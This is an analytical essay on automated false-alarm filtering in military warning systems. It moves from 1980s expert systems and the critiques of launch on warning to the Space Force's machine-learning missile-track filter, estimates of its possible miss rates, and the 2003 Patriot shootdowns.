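The program could also raise false alarms. It issued an alert when all the conditions were in its memory at the same time, even if they had not been true at the same time. If a hostile ship entered an area and left, and a ship from another hostile country arrived later, CAT might still have the first ship's closest approach in memory and warn of a force of two. Gadbois considered accepting only facts that CAT had inferred within a short period of one another. But CAT might have inferred a ship's nationality long before the ship came close, and the time limit would then suppress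 a correct warning. He suggested separate limits for facts that change at different speeds, since an aircraft's position goes out of date sooner than a ship's.

CAT selected what to show rather than filtering false alarms in the strict sense. An attack that matched nobody's alert would normally have produced no warning, and the officer could not ask why an alert had not triggered. Gadbois judged the program flexible and its explanations well organised, but he gave no count of correct warnings, false alarms or misses.

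### Two designs for assessing threats

Army intelligence analysts have a similar problem with battlefield reports. *Expert System for Tactical Indications and Warning (I&W) Analysis*, by Kiremidjian, Clarkson and Lenat, proposed a program to help them predict an enemy attack. Two of the three worked for the defence contractor ESL and the other at Stanford University. The sample report in their paper is dated June 1983.

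Their program would first have combined thousands of separate reports into *indicators*, general statements such as "artillery is well forward and massed", and then reasoned from those. One sample rule activates this indicator with high probability if, within two hours, a reliable image shows all of a division's guns in place with extra batteries beside them, and if radio traffic and supplies are also increasing. Another rule then alerts the analyst to expect more communications and engineering work within two hours. If these signs appear, they support the scenario that an attack is being prepared.

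The sample report also rates its sources from 0 to 100, with images at 80, prisoners of war at 50 and refugees at 30. To reduce the risk of deception, the three wanted rules to cover how indicators fitted together as well as the individual reports.

They also planned a filter that would use specialists' rules to remove reports at the start because of their time, place or subject. For example, movements of small units might be insignificant for warning. Removing these reports would save a great deal of work, but an enemy who knew the rule could evade the filter by moving his forces in small units.

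Another sample rule covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If troops disperse, dig in, carry protective equipment and show similar signs, the program puts the probability that the enemy will use such weapons within 24 hours at 50 per cent, or 90 per cent if the enemy has used them before. Kiremidjian and colleagues acknowledged that a nuclear battlefield had no precedent and that the rules for it would have to rest on judgments about hypothetical tactics, so the two percentages are opinions, even though they look like measurements.

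Their published plan for this battlefield program included no test results. They intended to run a first version on a case, show its errors to a specialist, add the rules he suggested and repeat the process. ESL was already developing a related prototype for strategic warning, which concerns signs that a country is preparing for war.

*An Expert System For Multispectral Threat Assessment And Response* (Steinberg, 1987) outlined an automatic system to defend a combat aircraft. The system would represent an engagement as a series of states, such as the enemy finding the aircraft, tracking it, or firing. Sensors can observe signs of each state, so the system could estimate the current state and the time left until the next. It would then choose a manoeuvre or countermeasure to keep the enemy from reaching the next state or force it back to an earlier one. Steinberg called this a concept, and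 his abstract mentions no prototype or trial.

A pilot with seconds before impact has little time to review a classification, but a wasted decoy is a small loss, so a low threshold would be sensible here.

### Rules that choose a radar's threshold

Another group of engineers used rules to decide how a radar should set its threshold. A radar receives echoes from aircraft, but also unwanted echoes, called *clutter*, from rain, waves and hills. A *constant false alarm rate* (CFAR) processor estimates the clutter around each point from the neighbouring points, multiplies the estimate by a fixed factor to set the threshold, and reports a target only if the echo is stronger than that threshold.

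There are several ways to make the estimate, and each fails in some conditions. One method averages the echoes from 16 neighbouring points and multiplies the result by 8 to set the threshold. At a coastline, eight points over land might return echoes of strength 1 and eight over rough sea echoes of strength 10. The average is then 5.5 and the threshold 44, so a large wave with an echo of 50 causes a false alarm. A second method averages the two sides separately and uses the higher average. This raises the threshold to 80, which rejects the wave but would also reject an aircraft with an echo of 60.

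If one neighbouring point contains another aircraft with an echo of 200 and the rest are quiet, the plain average rises to 13.4 and the threshold to about 108, so the radar misses the aircraft with an echo of 60. A third method sorts the 16 echoes by strength and uses one of them, such as the twelfth from the bottom, instead of the average. The threshold is then 8, and the radar reports the weaker aircraft.

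*Expert system constant false alarm rate (CFAR) processor*, a US Air Force patent by Wicks, Baldygo and Brown, describes software that chooses among CFAR methods. The software measures the statistical pattern of the clutter, then applies rules to this and to maps, weather and existing tracks to select a method for each area. It can also run several methods and combine their results. According to the patent, radars then in service used one method everywhere.

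This work came somewhat later than the other systems. *Intelligent use of CFAR algorithms* (1993), an interim report, describes a prototype. For the patent, Wicks and colleagues simulated a radar surrounded by a ring of clutter and compared their processor with plain averaging. They expected their processor to detect more targets with fewer false alarms, which is plausible wherever the rules identify the clutter correctly. However, simulating a known kind of clutter cannot show how the rules would handle a kind the designers had left out.

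The radar rules are less prone to the mistake that headquarters made at Pearl Harbor, because they use no theory about what an enemy is likely to do. But they reject echoes before the software has formed a track, and the operator never sees those echoes.

### Nuclear warning and the computer scientists' replies

In the 1980s, much of the argument about computers and nuclear war concerned *launch on warning*, a policy of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, reviewed several plans that would have given software a larger role. The most detailed, suggested by the physicist Richard Garwin, was to launch about 50 missiles on the evidence of infrared satellites alone. US leaders would only have had to confirm that a massive attack was under way, and the rest would have followed a fixed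 plan. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, would have had to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch.

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983, a five-year plan costing $600 million, introduced rule-based programs to military threat assessment. The plan included a battle-management system that would follow incoming reports, suggest actions and send out orders. Borning believed that DARPA meant to link such systems to nuclear forces, partly because the plan required some vehicles to work amid high radiation. The radiation requirement is weak evidence, since a vehicle might need to meet it merely to survive on a nuclear battlefield.

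In *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, written with the group Computing and Social Responsibility, Henry Thompson opposed the use of expert systems in nuclear launch decisions. He argued against the belief that such a program could reliably decide whether the other side had launched its missiles. He described this belief as common among planners but did not name a specific proposal.

Thompson granted that engineers might build reliable hardware and software that did exactly what its specification required, but he objected that the specification itself could overlook a case. A billing program that follows its rules correctly may send a bill for £0.00 because nobody considered customers who owe nothing. The company then apologises and corrects the rule. The Greenland radar's mistake about the moon was of the same kind. Thompson concluded that automatic decisions are unsafe when the situations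 are too varied to list in advance and a mistake would leave nobody able to correct the rules, as is the case with launch on warning.

Borning similarly argued that a battle-management program would probably respond usefully only to situations its experts had foreseen. Mathematical proof would not solve this problem, because it can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may still omit something nobody foresaw, such as radar echoes from the moon. Simulation has the same weakness, because test designers include only the circumstances they have thought of.

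### How far the objections apply to a filter

These arguments are convincing against a program that launches missiles. But how convincing they are against a program that labels warnings depends on what happens to a warning that none of its rules cover.

If the rules describe harmless events and the software passes everything else to the staff, a gap in the rules produces another false alarm. With no rule for the rising moon, the alert would have reached the staff, as it did in 1960, and they would have had to reject it themselves. The danger in this design is that a real attack could fit the description of a harmless event and be removed. If the rules instead describe attacks and the software removes everything else, a gap makes it miss an attack. CAT's alerts worked this way. For nuclear warning, the first design is clearly safer, although it saves less work.

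Testing is a harder problem, even with missile tests to supply real launches. A filter that labels 300 test launches correctly could still have a miss rate of about 1 per cent, because a filter with that rate would label all 300 correctly about once in 20 attempts. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 launches without an error. Borning made the general point that such testing takes prohibitively long when errors are rare. Even if the testing were completed, the result would apply only to launches like those in the tests, and an enemy could attack differently.

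Corrections can introduce new errors, and Borning cited an estimate that between 20 and 50 per cent of corrections to software do. Kiremidjian and colleagues counted it as an advantage that programmers can add or delete a rule without affecting the others. The text of the other rules does stay the same, but the rules share a store of facts and their certainties combine, so a new rule can change the system's conclusions. Suppose someone adds a reasonable rule to the invented example, that if the launch comes from a known test site, the warning is false, with a weight of 0.5. When the source moves and only rule C remains, the combined certainty is now 0.72 + 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.86, so the label stays on a moving source.

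Uncertain data cause problems even when every rule is sensible. Borning described a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving towards the Mediterranean. An American general reportedly feared that this could trigger NATO's plan for a massive nuclear attack. The reported jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on an exercise.

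If a program had given each of the four reports a certainty of only 0.5 as evidence of a Soviet attack, the formula above would have produced a combined certainty of 0.94. Looking for indicators that fit together works well against an enemy who fakes one of them, but poorly when the same crisis makes people read every report as a threat.

Rules still have the advantages of speed and consistency, since they treat the same facts the same way at any hour. Kiremidjian and colleagues mentioned the shortage and rapid turnover of experienced analysts, which makes this consistency more valuable. However, it also means that a bad rule gives the wrong result every time it applies.

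Showing the reason for each rejection is also an advantage, but probably more for the people who review a filter's mistakes afterwards than for the operator who has to catch them. In Gadbois's experience, engineers could use CAT's full chain of reasoning to check the program, but most users did not ask for it and preferred a short list of conditions and matching data. In nuclear warning, where the first assessment is due within about three minutes of detection, operators may not read even a short list.

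bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a more recent overview from a German research institute, goes further. It claims that staff have too little time to check a machine's decision and "can only believe what the machine delivers". Petrov, whose case the same text recounts, did not believe it. But he had reasons from outside the system, and an operator without such reasons might well have no better option than to accept the output. Thompson's advice to keep expert systems as advisers under human supervision is sound only where the supervisor has the time and the information to disagree.

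### From written rules to learned classifiers

Engineers build a *learned classifier* by giving a program many past warnings, each labelled real or false, so no specialist has to state the rules. The program adjusts a large set of numerical weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, then uses those weights to score new warnings. According to bidt, the growing military use of artificial intelligence depends on the large amounts of data that modern sensors and networks supply.

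A program that learns from examples avoids some of the difficulties of written rules. Specialists often recognise a false alarm without being able to explain how, but the program can still learn from their decisions. A rule that tests whether a source has moved for 30 seconds gives opposite results at 29 and 31 seconds, while a classifier can weigh gradual changes in movement, brightness and position together. Engineers can also compare the classifier's scores with what past warnings turned out to be, so a score can correspond to a measured frequency, whereas the certainty values of the 1980s were guesses. That frequency holds only as long as the base rate matches the training data.

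A classifier's reasons are harder to see than an expert system's. A classifier might give the warning in the earlier example a score of 0.93 for "false", but that number would come from thousands of small weights, with no readable rule about clouds. Engineers can estimate which measurements influenced the score most, which helps but doesn't give an officer an argument to check against the weather report. A programmer can correct an expert system by deleting a bad rule, but correcting a classifier usually requires new examples and retraining, which may change its scores for warnings it used to classify correctly.

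The objection about unforeseen situations also applies to classifiers. Written rules can mishandle a warning caused by the moon because no specialist mentioned the moon, and a classifier can mishandle it because the moon was not among its training examples. A rule-based program may find that no rule applies, and its designer can decide in advance to send such warnings to a person. But an ordinary classifier scores every input and may assign very high confidence to one unlike anything in its training data. Engineers can add a separate test for unfamiliar warnings, but that test also needs a threshold. If they set it to catch every unusual warning, the crew gets back much of the work the filter was supposed to save.

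## The US Space Force's filter for false missile tracks

The US Space Force has paid for a machine-learning classifier that separates real missile tracks from false ones. The project, False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, uses data from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the US satellites that detect the heat of missile launches. The Space Force and its contractor, Northrop Grumman, have published only a few figures about the filter, but these are enough to estimate roughly how much work it would save the crews and how many real events it could miss without any misses appearing in the published test.

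### Origin and design

The proposal came from people who maintain the warning system. Anita McCorvey leads more than 75 military staff, civilians and contractors at Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that buys and supports its equipment. In 2022 the command held its first "Fight Tonight" contest for employees' ideas on how to improve existing systems quickly. Kane reports in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC's inaugural Fight Tonight Competition* that the contest drew more than 80 entries and the filter took first place. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that the prize was $3 million and the project's total budget was $5.4 million. McCorvey said the contest had spared her the "arduous" normal budget process.

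The classifier uses dozens of features of each track, including its motion, speed and altitude, to label the track real or false as the data arrive. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, also mentioned shape in an interview with C4ISRNET. Such features can easily separate many real tracks from false ones, as the motion test on earlier American satellites did. The developers do not appear to have published the full list of features or the type of algorithm.

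The Space Force planned to add the classifier without disturbing the software that already processes SBIRS data, so the classifier presumably receives tracks that the older software has formed. It could then remove a false track, but it could not recover a missile whose detections the older software had failed to join into a track. Any real missile tracks that the classifier removed by mistake would add to the number of missiles missed.

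Northrop Grumman based the filter on SBIRS's archive of real and false tracks, according to the company's web page *Ground Systems*. The filter has therefore learned only from what the satellites have already recorded.

### What the figures mean for the crews

According to both Space Force announcements, personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Both also cite a study in which the algorithms removed 80 per cent of false tracks. Northrop Grumman's web page gives 70 per cent and does not explain the difference, which could come from different data or a different threshold. The numbers in the table below are calculated from these published figures and are not official data.

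| | No filter | 80% of false tracks removed | 70% of false tracks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events a month | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| False tracks a month | 6,495 | 1,299 | 1,948 |
| Average time between tracks | 7 minutes | 33 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Share of tracks that are real | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 360 |

If the 80 per cent figure is right, the crews would have about 1,300 tracks to examine each month instead of 6,500. If the filter removes only 70 per cent, they would have about 1,950, which is 50 per cent more.

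With either filter, nearly every track on the screen would still be false, so the cry-wolf effect would remain a risk. An operator who dismissed every track that got past the better filter would miss every missile but still be right about 99.6 per cent of those tracks.

The saving may also shrink. Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. If new satellites produced five times as many, a filter that removed 80 per cent of them would leave the crews with about as many as they had before the filter was introduced.

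Five real events a month is hard to reconcile with Hayes's account that crews at Buckley Space Force Base see six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift. With two shifts a day, that would be 360 to 1,200 missiles a month. If all of them were counted among the 6,500 potential events, between about one in 18 and one in five of those events would be real. Perhaps "real event" means something narrower than any missile launch, or the 1,200 false alarms include signals that the 6,500 do not. Sodders does not define either term. The ratio of 1,200 to one is the only official figure, but it may not describe what an operator sees on the screen.

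### How many real events the filter could miss

The study used more than 100,000 real and false tracks, and according to the Space Force it "proved" that the filter could remove the 80 per cent without discarding any real event. As the earlier example of 300 test launches showed, a clean result still allows some misses. If the filter misses a share m of real events, the chance that it misses none of n independent events is

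(1 − m)ⁿ

The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives approximately

m = 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The value is an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence, so the true miss rate could be much lower, or zero.

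The strength of the study's evidence therefore depends on how many real events it included, and no public source seems to give that number. If the proportion of real events was the same as in the crews' normal work, 100,000 tracks would have contained about 83. The next table, again arithmetic, shows the bound for this number and for larger ones. The last column assumes 65 real events a year, based on 5.4 a month.

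| Real events in the study | Upper bound on the miss rate | Upper bound on real events missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 3.6% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 0.004 |

At 6,500 tracks a month, 100,000 tracks are about 15 months of work. If the study had the same mix of real and false tracks as operations, a filter that missed two real events a year could have passed this test without an error. No misses in 15 months is compatible with a long-run average of three in 15 months, or 2.3 a year. This holds even if the official ratio is wrong and those months contained 8,000 real events instead of 83, because more real events lower the bound on the miss rate but proportionally increase the number of events that could be missed.

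The engineers may well have used a mix with a higher share of real events. Eighty-three examples are few for training a classifier on dozens of features, and the engineers could have added more from their archive. But at 65 real events a year, they would have needed about 15 years of data to collect 1,000 real events.

The study's evidence could be weaker than the table suggests, because neither announcement mentions how many of the tracks the engineers kept back for testing. A classifier can do very well on tracks it was trained on and worse on new ones, and the rule of three applies only to real events that were not in its training data.

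The labels are another possible weakness. The Space Force described the algorithms as "informed by operational data logs". If those logs recorded the crews' decisions, a real launch that a crew had wrongly dismissed would have entered the archive as a false track. The classifier would then have learned to repeat the crew's mistake, and the repeated mistake would have counted as a correct answer in the study. Analysts could have prevented this by checking the archive against radar data or other intelligence, and may have done so.

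The real events may also have resembled one another. If 40 of 83 launches were tests of one missile from one site, the filter's success with all 40 would be little more informative than its success with the first few. Using 83 as n would then make the bound too low.

One natural way to arrive at the 80 per cent figure is to raise the threshold until it is about to reject the lowest-scoring real event, then count the false tracks below it. This would guarantee no misses among the events used to set the threshold. But the next real event, even if it was of the same general kind, would have a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring lower than all n previous ones. For 83 events that is 1.2 per cent, or a little under one miss a year. It is unknown whether Northrop Grumman used this method, but the phrase "without discarding any real-world events" would fit it.

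However, two satellites may see the same launch, so a single missile can produce more than one track. The filter could then discard one of them and the crew would still receive a warning of the launch.

### Missiles and attacks that the archive does not contain

The rule of three applies only to future events of the same kind as those in the study. Stengel said that when other countries modify their weapons or introduce new ones, the developers have to add them to the training scenarios. Until the developers add a new missile, the filter can classify it only by its resemblance to older missiles and known false tracks.

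Many new missiles would probably pass the filter, because a hot object that climbs and accelerates steadily looks very different from a cloud. The filter is more likely to reject a missile that differs from earlier missiles in the same way that false tracks do. As an invented example, suppose that every real missile in the archive burned for at least 60 seconds, while most false tracks lasted less than 40. The classifier would learn that a short track is probably false. It would then give a low score to a new missile whose motor burned out after 35 seconds, even though the satellite had detected it. Testing the filter on another 50,000 old launches would not reveal the problem.

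If developers wait to retrain the filter until they have seen a new missile fly, it may miss the first flights. They can instead simulate the missile's track beforehand from intelligence about its motor, but the simulation will only be as accurate as that intelligence. Wars provide many real examples of shorter-range missiles, so the filter should improve fastest against those.

It is harder to judge how the filter would perform in a nuclear attack, because no archive contains one. It may still work well, since most of the missiles would be of types that their owners had tested, and each would produce much the same heat as it had in the tests. If the filter had a 3.6 per cent chance of missing each missile, independently of the others, it would reject about seven tracks out of 200 and pass the other 193, which would be ample warning.

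The errors might not be independent, however, because all 200 missiles could be of one type, and the attacker could choose the hour, the weather and the angle of the sun. Missiles launched from neighbouring silos within seconds of each other would also look different from a single test launch. If the older software joined detections from two of them into one track, the track would appear to show a single object jumping sideways at an impossible speed, and the classifier might reject it as a reflection. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, acknowledged in September 2026 that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects".

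If an attack began with a single missile, as Russian officers had reason to fear in 1995, and the filter discarded that missile's track, there would be no other tracks to reveal the attack. The filter's record on past launches is therefore good evidence of how it would perform in missile tests and regional wars, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform at the start of a nuclear war, when a miss would do the most harm.

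### Whether the operator sees the rejected tracks

The Space Force and Northrop Grumman have given different descriptions of what happens to a doubtful track. The Space Force expected the filter to "significantly reduce false events presented to operators". McCorvey said that eliminating false tracks was essential in a conflict and that she wanted to minimise what the operator had to read. These statements most naturally mean that the operator never sees a track that the filter rejects.

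Stengel said the software shows the operator a suspect track with, in effect, the warning that "this doesn't seem like a real missile", and the operator decides. He added that he had never heard of replacing the person in such work and that the filter was "all about assisting".

The two accounts could both be true. The filter might remove tracks with very low scores and show the operator those with middling scores under a warning label. It might also move rejected tracks to a separate list. Kane compared the project to "spam filters", and most email programs keep rejected messages in a folder that the user can open. Alternatively, the design may have changed, or one of the descriptions may have been imprecise.

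The difference determines how many of the filter's misses a person could correct. If the miss rate were at the bound of 3.6 per cent, a filter that discarded tracks unseen would lose about 2.3 real events a year. If the filter displayed the tracks instead, and the operator corrected nine out of ten wrong labels, the loss would fall to about one event in four years. If the operator corrected only four out of ten, the loss would be 1.4 events a year.

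He would have little practice at it. On these assumptions, the filter would label about 62,000 tracks false each year, and two or three of those labels (roughly one in 27,000) would be wrong. If five crews shared the shifts, each would encounter a wrong label about once every two years, which would give them little reason to keep checking.

Displaying every rejected track would also give up part of the saving, because an operator who checked each label properly would still have to examine 6,500 tracks a month. It is therefore hard to have both the full 80 per cent reduction and full assurance that a person makes the decision.

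*Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a research system for similar data that would give operators more than a label. It combines a filter for false data, a classifier that reports probabilities, and a tool for comparing a track with earlier ones, so operators could check the label on a doubtful track against past launches. The developers trained the system on synthetic satellite data and evaluated it with six Space Force satellite operators. That is enough to learn whether operators find the display useful, but far too few to measure how often they would catch a rare mistake.

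### Present status and the new ground system

The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operations by the second quarter of its 2025 financial year, which ended in March 2025. Stengel gave a similar date in his interview, which a Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance news list dates to January 2024. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that Northrop's software would go into the SBIRS ground stations and enter use in 2025.

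As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that it did. *Seven Advance to Finals in Annual SSC Fight Tonight Competition* (Sodders, 2024) and *Space Systems Command Funds Five Fight Tonight Solutions to Pressing USSF Challenges* (Sodders, 2026) report on later rounds of the contest and do not mention the filter, although reducing operators' workload was one of the themes in 2024. This is weak evidence that the project failed or ran late, because the reports were about new entries and the Space Force has reasons not to advertise which software its warning crews rely on.

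Meanwhile, the ground system around the filter has changed with the introduction of the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), a new set of computers and programs for infrared warning satellites. According to Space Operations Command, the 11th Space Warning Squadron, at Buckley, accepted the first hardware in April 2024 and a second delivery, which included new software for processing the satellites' data, on 23 September 2025. FORGE is meant to support both SBIRS and its successors.

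According to Space Systems Command, FORGE has four parts: a common software framework, the processing programs, command and control of the satellites, and ground stations that relay the data. Raytheon helped develop the framework, and a smaller company, SciTec, wrote the processing programs. Neither command's announcement mentions False Track Reduction.

Oxford (2025), in *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*, quotes Matt McHugh, an executive director of SciTec, as saying that the company uses artificial intelligence and machine learning "throughout the stack". He said that this was "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system", so that crews could detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer. McHugh was describing his own company's product, and he gave no miss rate or false-alarm rate. Greater sensitivity by itself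 would probably bring more false tracks, as Stengel said of better sensors. SciTec's programs might include a filter of their own that removes them, but McHugh's description is too general to show whether they do.

The old study's results may not carry over to FORGE, because Northrop Grumman's classifier learned from tracks formed by the earlier SBIRS software. If the new software can follow fainter signals for longer, a reflection that used to produce a ten-second track may now produce a 30-second one, and a classifier that associates short tracks with false alarms would be more likely to let it through. A faint missile that previously produced no track might now produce a short, broken one, which the classifier could reject. The developers would have to retrain the filter on FORGE tracks and test it again to find out whether the figures of 80 per cent and no misses hold for the new system.

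The satellites are changing too, and each new type of sensor will have its own characteristic false tracks, with no archive of them to train on at first. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the generation before SBIRS and was preparing to field a new generation. Six SBIRS satellites were in orbit in 2025, and the first of their main replacements was due for launch no earlier than March 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). GAO expected the replacements to have more sensitive sensors, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the 35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space*. SciTec's parent company, Firefly Aerospace, says that FORGE has also begun to use data from an experimental satellite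 with a wide field of view, according to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*.

### Alerts within five seconds

In September 2026, DIU invited companies to propose a much broader system, with replies due by the 24th. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* asks for software that combines satellite images, radar, video and intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software must deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but cope with bursts of about five gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) linked the request to the strain in recent wars on operators who have to decide quickly how to use scarce and expensive interceptors.

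The system would attach a confidence score to each alert and show its reasoning and the origin of its data. An operator could then see, for example, that an alert rested on one doubtful satellite reading, which he might not learn from Northrop Grumman's label. But a confidence score can mislead if it isn't adjusted for the base rate. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and it gives a new track a 90 per cent chance of being real, or odds of nine to one. If only one track in 1,200 is real in normal work, the correct odds are about 9 to 1,200, a chance of about 0.7 per cent. Engineers can correct the score for this, but they would have to change the correction when a war began and the base rate rose.

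DIU wants the alerts to support three workflows. With an "analyst in the loop", a person decides what to do about each alert. With a "human on the loop", the software normally proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. In an "automated" workflow, the alert goes straight to other software, and DIU asks for fast connections to command-and-control systems to allow this. A person is less likely to correct a wrong label in the second workflow than in the first, and has no chance to do so in the third.

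The five-second limit does not by itself require automation. In nuclear warning, crews have about three minutes for their first assessment, so a result after five seconds would leave them most of that time to check it. Defence against short-range missiles and drones allows less time, and a person who has to approve every alert may be the slowest part of the system there.

Companies must document their algorithms, their training and test data, and how they produced them, so that the government can evaluate the software. DIU would also favour companies that can test it on realistic operational cases and use synthetic data to represent future threats. Synthetic data could supply examples of an attack that no satellite has recorded, though Borning's objection to simulations applies to these examples too. The request sets numerical limits for delay and data volume, but none for the share of real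 threats that the software may miss. On accuracy, DIU would favour "significant" improvements over existing systems.

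## Patriot in 2003, the Vincennes in 1988 and a false intelligence report in 2026

Nobody has published evidence of how operators respond to the Space Force's filter. There is more evidence from air defence, where crews have used software to classify radar tracks since the 1980s and some of their mistakes led to official inquiries. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot missile system accepted the software's wrong classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes misread correct data and shot down an Iranian airliner.

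In both cases people mistook something harmless for an attack. The danger with a false-alarm filter is the opposite error, dismissing a real attack. The cases show what can keep an operator from correcting a wrong label, but they can't be used to estimate c, the chance that he corrects it. A crew may check a "false alarm" label harder than a "hostile" one, because accepting "false alarm" risks their lives, while accepting "hostile" is an attempt to protect themselves. They may also check it less, because dismissing an alert takes no action.

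### Two aircraft classified as missiles

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers for missiles that can hit aircraft or other missiles. Its software identifies each object the radar tracks by its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal. This signal is a coded radio question that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may have failed or the battery may lack the right codes.

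The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF inquiry into how a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003. Shortly before three in the morning, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, and had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their battery's software found that the Tornado's path met its criteria for an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, sent an IFF signal, got no reply and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

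The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. Both can be right if the crew took time to notice the symbol and their missile took time to arrive. A press account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures of automated systems, says the Tornado was about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, away. That would require a speed of 960 miles an hour, which is unlikely for an aircraft coming in to land. At half that speed, it would have been two minutes away.

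If the Patriot crew had waited another minute before firing, the Tornado might have been saved. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed. But if the symbol had been correct, the Patriot crew could have been killed while they waited.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reported that the software had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The supposed ballistic missile must have been the American fighter in which Lieutenant Nathan White died, a case that Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* mentions. The board's public summary does not explain why the software classified a fighter as a ballistic missile, and the full report is secret.

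According to Fox News, a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed a radar in response. The pilot apparently knew that a radar was tracking the aircraft but did not realize the radar was friendly.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending, and the crews stopped eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, or some 4,500 for every missile. The roughly 60 Patriot units in the region could together have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if the software mistook an aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, two million observations would have produced two such mistakes.

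Patriot crews fired at 11 objects in these figures, and nine were real missiles, so a crew that trusted the software would usually have been right. But the software's reliability depended on the label it gave. Nine of the ten supposed ballistic missiles were real. The only supposed anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, and the board's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired none, the base rate was zero and every such label in the war was wrong, however well the software could recognise a real one.

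The RAF inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and reflected the known threat from Iraq. The programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them very broad. Narrower criteria might have missed a missile that nobody knew Iraq had, and someone would have had to revise them for each war.

The two shootdowns cannot show how often Patriot crews corrected the software, because they include only the wrong labels that ended in a shot. The correction rate would be 90 per cent if crews had rejected 18 other wrong labels during the war (18 out of 20), and zero if they had rejected none. Neither the British nor the American summary says how many wrong labels crews rejected.

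### Identification faults and trust in the software

The RAF inquiry listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Some were faults in equipment or communications that would have misled even a sceptical crew, and others concerned how the Army had trained the crew to use the system. The table gives the main ones.

| What went wrong | Effect on the Patriot crew |
|---|---|
| The Tornado did not answer encrypted IFF signals, probably because of a power failure | They lacked the main sign that it was friendly |
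| The battery did not have the codes for an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used | They had no second IFF check |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | They could not see the wider air picture, and reached headquarters only by radio through another battery |
| The software's criteria were too broad | The screen showed the wrong symbol |
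| Training stressed speed and trust in the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms | They had little preparation for doubting the symbol |

The Tornado's crew could not have known about the first fault, because some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested the encrypted IFF before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also logged no fault, but there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF signal during the mission. McCarthy, who wrote an MIT thesis about the shootdown, reasonably calls the fault "presumed", since the inquiry inferred it largely from the lack of replies. If a power failure did disable the encrypted IFF, it may have disabled the unencrypted signal too, in which case the missing codes would have made no difference.

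According to the Ministry of Defence, an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The accident therefore depended on an identification fault unrelated to the crew's trust in software. The Defense Science Board wrote that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

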